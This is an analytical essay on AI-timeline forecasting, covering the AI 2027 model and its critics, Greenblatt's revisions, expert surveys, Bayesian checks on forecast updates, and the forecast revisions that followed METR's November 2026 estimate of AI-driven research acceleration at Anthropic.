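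In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two more ways to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. Their favorite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder:

log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] × 5 months = 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

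This gives May 2028. The threshold is less of a guess than the required time horizon, but the current uplift is hard to measure. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, and believed this was too low because developers who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic employees asked in April estimated it at 4 on average. With the other two inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

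In the other new method, the group extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue as its models improve, and guesses how much the company would earn when it first has an Automated Coder. Although Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, the group assumed current growth of only five to seven times a year because it expected a slowdown.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. His overall median moved to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030. Brendan Halstead, giving his own forecast for the first time, chose January 2029. But the same people chose the inputs for every method, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results.

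### The case against the *AI 2027* model

The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), he examined the original model's code and objected above all to one curve, to which the forecasters had given a probability of about 40%. On this curve, the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

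4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. Going from 15 minutes to ten years, the level Lifland required, takes about 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, a horizon sixty billion times shorter, adds only eight months. The curve seems a poor summary of the evidence about current AI, because it barely depends on how capable current AI is.

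titotal also ran the model backward. Its formula for how much AI speeds up research implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated the effect of AI tools at 3% to 30%. And although the second version of the model seemed to use a curve fitted to RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, the code used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves.

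He objected more broadly that METR's 11 data points were too few to choose between curves. He drew six curves that a forecaster could defend with some plausible story. Five reached Lifland's ten-year horizon, in mid 2026, late 2026, mid 2029, mid 2031 and 2035, and the sixth never reached it.

Later measurements have narrowed this range slightly. Starting from 15 minutes in April 2025, a doubling every seven months would give about an hour in May 2026, and a doubling every 3.5 months would give 3.3 hours. The disputed curve would give 2.4 hours without any extra speedup from AI research. METR measured 3.1 hours that month. The comparison is rough because METR's tasks had changed, but it counts against the slow trend. It doesn't settle whether growth follows a fast exponential or a still faster curve.

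Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* estimates that the main correction would have moved the group's median about nine months later. The group did not accept that the model was bad. Some important effects, such as AI speeding up its own development, have little data behind them, and leaving them out would also be an assumption. Kokotajlo and Lifland considered their forecast the best available and challenged critics to produce a better one. titotal declined because he thought any precise forecast of his own would also be shaky and would encourage overconfidence.

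In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a model must match past data, and he thinks the critic, titotal, sometimes demanded too close a match. That defense is more convincing for a rough future trend than for the RE-Bench curve, which readers could easily have mistaken for an input to the model.

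A later objection concerns how AI Futures Project compares the real pace of events with its scenario. In April 2026 the group estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction, while uplift was at only 17% of the predicted level by the group's own estimate. Revenue was at 80% of the predicted level. AI Futures Project replied in part that it had since lowered its estimate of how large the uplift was when the scenario began.

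### What "first principles" can mean here

In physics, a calculation from first principles starts from established laws and uses no numbers fitted to the result. No forecast of human-level AI meets that standard, because no known law connects computation, time horizons or revenue with the ability to replace an engineer. Forecasters can derive what follows from their assumptions, but they have to estimate those assumptions, partly from data and partly by judgment.

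Writing the assumptions down still makes mistakes easier to find. Crox could correct Cotra's approach by replacing a few numbers. By contrast, Lifland no longer remembers exactly why his median for AGI moved from 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024, according to AI Futures Project. He thinks a further three-year change in 2024 came partly from spending time with people who expected AGI sooner.

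A model can also limit how much a difference of opinion changes a forecast. Required horizons of one month and a hundred years differ by a factor of 1,200, or about ten doublings. If each doubling continues to take four months, that disagreement moves the date by less than three and a half years. This may also be part of the reason the three methods of August 2026 agreed, since fast growth puts very different thresholds only a few years apart.

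The forecast therefore depends most on the forecaster's opinion about whether the growth will last, which the model cannot settle. Kokotajlo and Lifland built the model together, but in August Kokotajlo was 90% confident that the Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% date was October 2070. Lifland allowed more for data shortages and undiscovered mistakes in the model.

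## How to tell a model-based forecast from a reaction

Kokotajlo and Lifland published their equations, yet Kokotajlo changed one of his inputs because a new AI system impressed him. A published model therefore doesn't prove that a forecast date came from the model. A forecaster who has never written an equation may have clear expectations and revise them consistently. Outsiders can learn more from what forecasters commit to before news arrives and which estimates they change afterward.

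### Expectations stated in advance

A forecaster who writes down what a result would mean before it arrives can't choose a convenient interpretation later. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, came close to doing this in 2025. He had described a scenario of fast progress in which AI companies would gain a lot from larger training runs and much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

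In August, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he compared this path with actual progress. On the fast path, AI might by then have had a time horizon of eight hours at a 50% success rate, but the newest model, GPT-5, had reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer record. Progress had sped up, but much less than on the fast path.

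Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. For the start of 2033 he went from 50% to 45%. His reasons form a chain:

- Automation by 2029 would probably require AI to complete month-long tasks at an 80% success rate by the start of 2028. That would take a doubling every 96 days. He expected one every 170 days, and gave the faster pace about a 25% chance.
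- Even then, he thought AI would probably need well over another year to automate research engineering.
- Automating the rest of AI research might take a further 3 to 18 months.

The probability for 2033 moved less because the same data also showed a steady, fast trend, which made him somewhat more confident that progress would not stall.

Readers can check whether the ten-point cut was a possible one. Suppose the only news was that the fast path had not appeared. Let q be the chance he had given that path, and x the probability of automation by 2029 that he would have held if it had appeared. Then

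25% = q · x + (1 − q) · 15%

Since x cannot exceed 100%, q must have been at least 12%. If q was 25%, x was 55%. Greenblatt writes that he had found the fast path "pretty plausible", so the cut is consistent with his earlier view. But he had not published q or x, so the check can only rule out a cut that was far too large.

His advance statement was also incomplete. In July, shortly before GPT-5 came out, he predicted that it would have a horizon of 2.75 hours. He added that a horizon of more than six hours would indicate fast progress and that a below-trend result would be evidence against it, but he did not say how much either result would change his probabilities. When a reader asked whether he was overreacting to a single model, he replied in a comment published by Redwood Research (2025) that most of the revision did not come from GPT-5 and that he had used its release as an occasion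 to write up the year so far.

By April 2026 he had reversed the revision. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he gave full automation by the end of 2028 a probability of perhaps 26%, almost exactly his original figure. Several models in a row had exceeded his expectations, and he identified one specific mistake. He had expected the 50% time horizon on software engineering (SWE) tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now estimated that it was about twenty times as long.

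A swing of ten points and back is too small to count as excess movement, and readers can see from his earlier statements which expectation failed. But those statements don't make the new number firm. He calls his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable" and says another week of thought had moved his dates moderately later.

### Conditional forecasts

Surveys can collect advance statements systematically by asking people for their current forecast and the forecast they would give if a certain result came in. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot with 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

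| Assumed result | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Success on month-long projects would reduce the gap between the groups from 12 points to 2.5, so seeing it could settle most of their disagreement. But if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the pilot would consider a threefold speedup more likely than not, while some superforecasters would remain much more skeptical.

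The experts' figure of 20.5% may mean that they already expected AI to succeed at such projects, or that they thought success would reveal little about the speed of progress. To tell which, we would need to know how likely they thought success was. For the superforecasters, we can calculate an upper limit from the table. Anyone who gives a speedup an 8% chance overall, and an 18% chance if AI succeeds, can give that success at most a 44% chance (8 ÷ 18).

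With only eight experts, the median is the average of the fourth and fifth answers, so it can shift noticeably when one person changes their mind. On some questions, participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and their written reasons suggest that they did not all understand the definitions the same way. METR describes the results as only suggestive.

People may also fail to revise as they said they would. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute followed up on its forecasters in a different field. Before a randomized trial ended, 77 superforecasters and biology experts predicted what share of novices would complete a set of laboratory tasks with and without language models. Their median forecasts were 27% with the models and 12% without, but the actual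 results were 5.2% with the models and 6.6% without.

Three months after the first survey, 65 respondents learned the results and again estimated the risk of a large disease outbreak caused by people. Their estimates fell in 26 cases, stayed the same in 30 and rose in 9. Respondents generally associated higher success in the laboratory with higher risk, so the nine increases were unexpected. Those nine people may have been reacting to something else, such as other participants' forecasts, which they also saw. A second round of the METR pilot could avoid this problem by showing people only the result.

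### Results that were already expected

In the METR pilot, both groups thought that scores above human level on RE-Bench, whose machine learning tasks take people about a day, would hardly change their forecasts. Many already expected such scores by 2027. A forecast based on a model should change little when an expected result arrives. As in the earlier GPT-4 example, someone who revises a lot after a result she was almost sure of must have had at least one number wrong.

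A forecast that stays the same after a new result is weaker evidence of a model, because the forecaster may ignore all news or consider that result irrelevant. One participant in the pilot doubted that RE-Bench captured novelty and open-ended planning, which would be a reason to disregard even a surprising score.

"Expected" here must mean "almost certain" rather than "in the middle of the range". Greenblatt notes that his dates would have moved earlier even if one important development, the point at which each doubling of the time horizon becomes easier than the last, had arrived exactly at his median. A small example shows why. Suppose HLMI requires two more steps, one after the other, and each is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 6 years. The nine possible totals, in order, are

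2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8, 12

so the median wait is 7 years. Now the forecaster learns that the first step will take 2 years, exactly its median. The possible totals are 3, 4 and 8, and her median falls to 4 years. Nothing surprising happened, but she no longer has to allow for the chance that the first step takes 6 years. Large revisions after middling results can therefore be correct when the forecaster had feared a long delay.

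### Recomputing the date

Another check is whether an outsider can put the new data into the old model and get the new date. In the comments on AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, a reader tried this with Greenblatt's forecasts. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every 125 days, AI would complete month-long tasks at 80% success in February 2029, about six months sooner than his August method implied. But his median date for full automation had become about two years earlier. Greenblatt replied that he also expected faster progress, more acceleration from AI itself, and an earlier start to the period in which doublings become easier. The new doubling time explained about a quarter of the change, and readers had to rely on his judgment for the rest until he published his reasons.

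A formula helps only if it produces the number in question. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considers the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff had reported in April. He doubted it, but explained what he would conclude if AI really were as useful as having everyone work four times as fast. His median for the Automated Coder would go from four years away to about 1.3. He also gives a formula for the speed of AI progress when staff work L times as fast:

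speed = ⅔ · L^0.55 + ⅓

He attributes two thirds of progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. Faster staff would improve only the algorithms. For L = 4, the formula gives about 1.76. He considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible, and these give results from 1.3 to 2.1.

Anyone can recompute these speeds, but they do not yield the 1.3 years. Greenblatt says that almost all the change in his date would come from concluding that AI was already closer to the milestone than he had thought, but he gives no equation for that step.

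Forecasters can show how much of a forecast comes from a model by publishing the model's output next to their own estimate. With Brendan Halstead's inputs, the model described by Lifland and colleagues gave a 70% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030 and an almost 90% chance that it would arrive by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Readers can reproduce the first pair of numbers and see how much he changed by hand.

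A forecast can be perfectly reproducible even if the model behind it is poor. Someone who moves her date three months earlier after every major release follows a rule that anybody can apply, but the rule doesn't depend on what the new system can do. Forecasters can also adjust the inputs of a serious model until it gives the date they already had in mind.

### Whether related forecasts fit together

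When a forecaster changes one date, her other dates should change in a way that fits her reason. If she now expects cheaper computing, most of her dates for AI abilities should move earlier, but perhaps not her date for a sturdier robot hand. Dates that all move together are weak evidence that she is using a model, since general excitement about AI would have the same effect.

The 2023 survey seems to fail this test, because the date for HLMI moved thirteen years while the dates for individual tasks moved one year on average. The tasks were already expected sooner than HLMI, which explains part of the difference. But Grace and colleagues report a standard deviation of two years around that average, so none of the 32 repeated tasks can have moved by as much as thirteen years.

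Perhaps most respondents had no joint model, a single picture of the future from which they derived all their dates. They may have answered each question separately, and the forecast date of a vague, distant event is easier to move by a decade than that of a concrete event a few years away.

A comparison within the 2023 answers supports this. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel by around 2030, and to prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem about 20 years later. That puts the mathematics at around 2050, no earlier than HLMI in 2047, even though HLMI includes the mathematics. If every respondent had put the mathematics before HLMI, the averaged curves would show the same order, apart from chance differences between the people who saw each question. The figures are rounded, but such a hard part of HLMI should not come at about the same time as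 the whole.

Researchers may instead have revised their view of the last steps. HLMI arrives only when machines can do the hardest remaining task, and most of the tasks in the survey were comparatively easy. Suppose that in 2022 a researcher expected AI to complete the listed tasks by 2032 and to reach HLMI 28 years later, in 2060. In 2023 she expects the tasks by 2031 and HLMI 16 years later, in 2047. Her answers are consistent because she has cut twelve years from the time she expects between the two.

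The forecast date for automating AI researchers moved 25 years earlier, which fits this explanation, since automated researchers could shorten the last stretch. But responses to a related argument do not fit. Respondents rated the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years, and the median respondent gave it an "even chance" of being broadly correct in both 2022 and 2023. If many people had shortened the last stretch because they expected automated research to speed everything up, the median answer should probably have risen, although the answer categories are broad enough to hide a small change.

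Each explanation probably holds for some respondents. The 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL makes it hard to believe that most of them had a joint model, but a minority who thought carefully about the last steps could have contributed much of the shift. AI Impacts could check this in a later survey by asking the same people when they would expect HLMI if AI had completed all the listed tasks by 2031. If that conditional date moved earlier from one survey to the next, respondents would have changed their minds about the last steps.

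### Why short-range accuracy does not settle it

In the 2025 AI Digest survey, how well people predicted recent progress gave little reason to trust early HLMI forecasts over later ones, or the reverse. Epoch AI compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. On the benchmark questions, where a higher score is better, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, so the difference is tiny. If the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 39% of the time.

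People with early HLMI dates tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, but those forecasts were neither clearly more accurate nor clearly less accurate. One reason is that someone can expect HLMI late without expecting benchmark scores to rise slowly. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They differ in particular on how well they think benchmarks measure progress toward HLMI.

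Suppose one model puts HLMI in 2031 and another in 2055, and both give a 70% chance that AI will pass a certain benchmark this year. The likelihood ratio between the models is 1 whether or not AI passes, so the result gives no evidence about which model to believe. A thousand such questions would not help either. They would measure how well the forecasters understand benchmarks rather than how well they can predict when HLMI will arrive.

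The comparison also covers a narrow range of opinion. Half of the survey's participants expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four fifths of the "later" group expected it in the 2030s. Few participants had dates like Erdil's.

The survey's median short-range forecast for FrontierMath almost exactly matched the result, but it combined two sets of answers that missed in opposite directions. People who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record from 2% to about 25%, were around 30% too low, while those who answered afterward were around 10% too high.

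Short-range results help test rival models when the models predict different results. Greenblatt's fast path implied a long time horizon by August 2025, so that month's results could contradict it. The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between short-range accuracy and views on long-term risk in the 2022 tournament, but the tournament includes a question of this kind that is still unresolved. Participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 to 1 in the experts' favor. If he does not, which both groups thought more likely, the ratio will be only 1.09 to 1 (99 ÷ 91) in the superforecasters' favor, which will hardly change anyone's mind.

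The METR pilot also suggests that people can agree about AI itself and still disagree widely about its consequences. Participants gave probabilities for four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold speedup of AI progress, but the gap did not close.

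### One revision taken apart

A revision can combine new data, a re-estimated trend and a change of judgment, as the AI Futures Project's did in April 2026. An invented example shows how to separate them.

In January 2026 a forecaster observes a time horizon of 1 hour. She assumes that an Automated Coder needs a horizon of 1,024 hours, about half a working year, and that the horizon doubles every six months. Getting from 1 hour to 1,024 takes ten doublings, or 60 months, so she forecasts an Automated Coder in January 2031.

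By July her model implies a horizon of 2 hours. If she observed that, nine doublings would remain, and her date would still be January 2031. Instead she observes 4 hours, refits the trend, and gets a doubling every five months. She then tries the new system, is impressed, and lowers the required horizon to 256 hours. Her new date is January 2029, two years earlier.

| Step | Doublings left | Months per doubling | Wait from July 2026 | Date | Shift |
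|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected result | 9 | 6 | 54 months | January 2031 | none |
| New data: horizon is 4 hours | 8 | 6 | 48 months | July 2030 | 6 months earlier |
| Re-estimation: faster doubling | 8 | 5 | 40 months | November 2029 | 8 months earlier |
| Judgment: lower requirement | 6 | 5 | 30 months | January 2029 | 10 months earlier |

Only six months of the shift come from putting the new measurement into the old model. The shares depend on the order of the steps. If she lowered the requirement before refitting the trend, judgment would account for 12 months and re-estimation for 6. Averaging over all six orders gives 5.5 months for data, 7.5 for re-estimation and 11 for judgment.

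The invented forecaster also uses judgment when she re-estimates the trend, because she has to choose which measurements to include. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, but that the trend in models released from 2024 on was about twice as fast. A high measurement can also be a one-time jump rather than the start of a steeper trend. Greenblatt thought this was possible in 2025, when the data were consistent with a jump at the release of o3 and nearly ordinary progress afterward. If the forecaster treated the 4-hour result as a jump, she would keep the six-month doubling time and drop the eight-month shift in her forecast that came from refitting.

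An outsider with her equation and data can reproduce her revision as far as November 2029. The remaining ten months come from her decision to cut the requirement to 256 hours. That decision would also follow from what she already believed if she had written in January that a system this useful to programmers would make her cut the requirement that far. Otherwise, a colleague who was equally impressed could just as reasonably choose 512 hours and arrive at June 2029.

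## A test case: the revisions of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Five days later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to 2027, and other forecasters also revised their dates that month. The AI Futures Project had published its probabilities in August, so readers can check how surprising the news was under its model and how much of the new date came from that model.

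### What METR found at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

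METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. A chart reproduced in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, shows the index's yearly gain rising from about 15 points to about 29 around October 2025. METR estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

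The ratio depends on the method. Other assumptions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR then guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thought other factors had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

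Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", reasoning that it could help other developers move faster. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and the evidence for ruling out training computation. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A forecaster outside Anthropic therefore has to decide how far to trust the judgment of people who have seen that evidence.

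### From a speedup to a date

The AI Futures Project first worked out how much of the speedup came from AI. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI alone had multiplied the old rate by

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

The group used a speedup of 1.7, which had less than a 4% chance even in its most aggressive August model. In August, it had written that better modeling and evidence made it "somewhat more confident" in its forecasts.

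The group's comparison of actual progress with its own scenario also changed abruptly. In July, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) raised the group's estimate of measurable progress from about 65% to about 75% of the scenario's pace. In November, the group estimated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Both estimates can be true because the first covers many measures and the second covers only one.

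The group then estimated the date of SAR in several ways.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in software uplift per point of Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's chart of how far it has automated research tasks | late 2027 |
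| Tom Davidson's simple model, if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through software alone | 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |

The first method assumes that automation will keep speeding up research. The straight-line method leaves out any further speedup and still gives a date in 2027, because progress is already faster than it used to be.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on METR's estimate, on reports by AI companies' staff or on Anthropic's own data. One error about Anthropic could therefore shift several dates together.

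Lifland and colleagues all concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's forecast changed more, since his August median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, had been January 2030.

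### Filtering is Bayes' rule by counting

Each run of the AI Futures Model produces a speedup for November 2026 and a date for SAR. The team left the equations and input ranges unchanged, discarded the runs whose speedup did not match the new estimate, and took the median SAR date of the rest.

This procedure is called conditioning. In symbols,

P(SAR before 2028, given a speedup of 1.7) = P(both) / P(speedup of 1.7)

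Suppose, using invented numbers, that 3,000 of 10,000 runs reach SAR before 2028, 400 runs match the speedup, and 280 runs do both. Before the news, the forecast for SAR before 2028 is 3,000 / 10,000 = 30%. After it, only the runs that match the speedup count, so the forecast is 280 / 400 = 70%. Nobody has to judge how impressive the news was, because the model already linked the speedup to the date.

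Filtering also changes what the runs imply about the present. In the median matching run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. People could test this claim now, and it is in tension with METR's finding that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training. An AI could have good taste and still lack other skills, but the tension is a reason to be wary of the February date.

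The team also tried adding a second condition, an AI-driven speedup of 1.2 in May 2026. This gave later dates for SAR because it implied slower growth than in most runs that matched only the November figure.

### Why the result also counts against the model

Conditioning gives the right answer if the model is right. But a result that had less than a 4% probability under the model is also evidence that the model is wrong.

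Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure of the model in August, and that a speedup of 1.7 had a 20% chance under the alternatives taken together. Her odds in favor of the model were 9 to 1. The speedup was five times as probable under the alternatives as under the model, so the news lowers her odds to 9 to 5 and her confidence in the model to 64%.

Her forecast for SAR must now combine two answers. In the invented example, the filtered model gives a 70% chance before 2028. If the alternatives give 30%, her overall probability is

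0.64 × 70% + 0.36 × 30% ≈ 56%

If they give 90%, it is about 77%. Doubting the model can therefore move the date earlier or later, depending on why the model failed. If it underestimated how useful AI is to researchers, progress may be even faster than the filtered runs imply. If the speedup came from something outside the model that will soon run out, the filtered runs are misleading.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusion, and they called their analysis highly preliminary. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. Most of their simpler extrapolations do not use the full model, which gives some protection against errors in it.

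Filtering on 1.7 also ignores measurement error by treating an uncertain estimate as known. With AI's share held at 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speedup becomes 1.24 to 2.6 for AI's part, and the all-developer figure of 1.4 becomes 1.32.

Another invented example shows how much this can matter. A model gives a 70% chance to a true speedup of 1.2, 26% to 1.4 and 4% to 1.7. An evaluator would report 1.7 with a probability of 10%, 30% and 60% in these three cases. After such a report, the probability that the speedup really is 1.7 is

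0.04 × 0.6 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.26 × 0.3 + 0.04 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

Someone who trusted both the model and these error rates would conclude that the evaluator had probably overestimated. METR's staff had seen more than the index, so a large error may be less likely than in this example. But a forecaster who accepts 1.7 outright is making a judgment to trust METR far more than her own August model.

### Tadepalli's objections

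Karthik Tadepalli first explained METR's assessment in a piece that largely agreed with it. Later in November, he described why he had become less comfortable with that position in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026).

The most important objection for human-level AI is that METR measured progress toward automating AI research specifically. People who expect superintelligence late often accept that AI research will be automated soon, but think progress elsewhere will have to wait for, say, data from other fields. METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds about that. The evidence bears even less on HLMI, which includes physical work. News coverage could easily hide the difference between automating AI research and reaching superintelligence. For example, Defense One's headline for Croxton (2026), *'I was seriously wrong'*, said that superintelligent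 AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

Tadepalli also suggests a rival cause, faster growth in the computation that researchers use for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but not in experimental computation. He expects that Anthropic has increased the latter faster than before, because more productive researchers can make use of more experiments.

The size of this effect can be estimated with Greenblatt's formula for the speed of progress. Adding experimental computation C, measured relative to its trend, with an exponent of 0.45 reproduces Tadepalli's numbers:

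speed = ⅔ · L^0.55 · C^0.45 + ⅓

L is how many times as fast staff work. Doubling C alone gives a speedup of 1.24, as Tadepalli reports. Without extra computation, staff would have to work 4.7 times as fast to produce a total speedup of 1.9. With C doubled, they would have to work 2.7 times as fast, and AI alone would account for a speedup of about 1.5.

In that case AI would still matter about twice as much as the added computation, whereas Tadepalli expects the two to matter roughly equally. For them to be equal, experimental computation would have to be about 2.6 times its trend, and AI alone would give a speedup of only 1.36. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing one figure. But the two causes are not fully separate, since by Tadepalli's argument Anthropic would have bought the extra computation partly because AI had made its researchers more productive.

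Tadepalli next questions self-reported productivity gains. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff used emoji reactions to say how much the latest model sped up their work, and the reported speedup reached twelvefold in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli had earlier used a sevenfold gain to show that AI could explain most of the acceleration. But he then calculated that if the gain were that large, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental computation, to giving up frontier AI. He doubts that its researchers would agree.

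The second percentage follows from the formula. A sevenfold increase in speed raises research output as much as a 7^(0.55/0.45) ≈ 10.8-fold increase in experimental computation, so a 91% cut in that computation would cancel the gain.

When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computation or 40% of its staff to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to working about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. He expects the true figure to be slightly higher.

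The comparison is less damaging than it seems. The OpenAI researchers work at a different company, and they compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, which was already available in December 2025, so their answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 added. Still, there were good reasons to distrust self-reports. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

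Doubts about self-reports weaken both the extrapolation that gave mid-2028 and the claim that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. They do not affect the benchmark index, whose faster growth would still need another explanation.

Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which caught up on public benchmarks even though its reported research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like what METR described at Anthropic. If AI assistance now determined which company leads, DeepMind should have fallen behind. He concedes that a gap may remain between the companies' unreleased models.

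Finally, he calls people's revisions "suspiciously asymmetric". Whether a lopsided reaction is an error depends on how likely people had thought the news was. In the earlier example, a forecaster at 30% for SAR before 2028 gave the speedup a 4% chance and moved to 70% when it appeared. If it had not appeared, she should have moved only to

(30% − 0.04 × 70%) / 0.96 ≈ 28%

A rise of 40 points and a fall of 2 are consistent. But if she had thought the speedup 40% likely, its absence should have taken her down to

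(30% − 0.4 × 70%) / 0.6 ≈ 3%

Anyone who made a large revision after METR's result, yet says the result was roughly what they expected, should have been prepared to move a long way in the other direction had the result been different. The AI Futures Project can defend its lopsided reaction by citing the probability it gave in August, but most people who reacted online had not recorded one.

Readers can put other values into the formula in Tadepalli's post and see what changes, which is one sign of a model-based forecast. His overall conclusion, that superintelligence in 2027 is unlikely, relies more on judgment because it depends heavily on the step from automated research to other abilities. He writes that he has not thought enough about that debate to enter it.

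### Mowshowitz and the evidence that was already public

Zvi Mowshowitz thought the revisions went in the right direction but came late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) made only minor changes to his own forecasts after METR's assessment because he had already made major ones. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He was surprised that so many people were surprised, including METR's staff and Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

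His evidence is that Anthropic had already published similar figures. About six weeks earlier, its documentation gave a speedup of 1.5 or more for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for a Haiku model. METR got its figure of 1.9 by adding recent internal models to much the same index.

Other signs were older. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an August report in which Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR calculated from the private version of the report that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had shown that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

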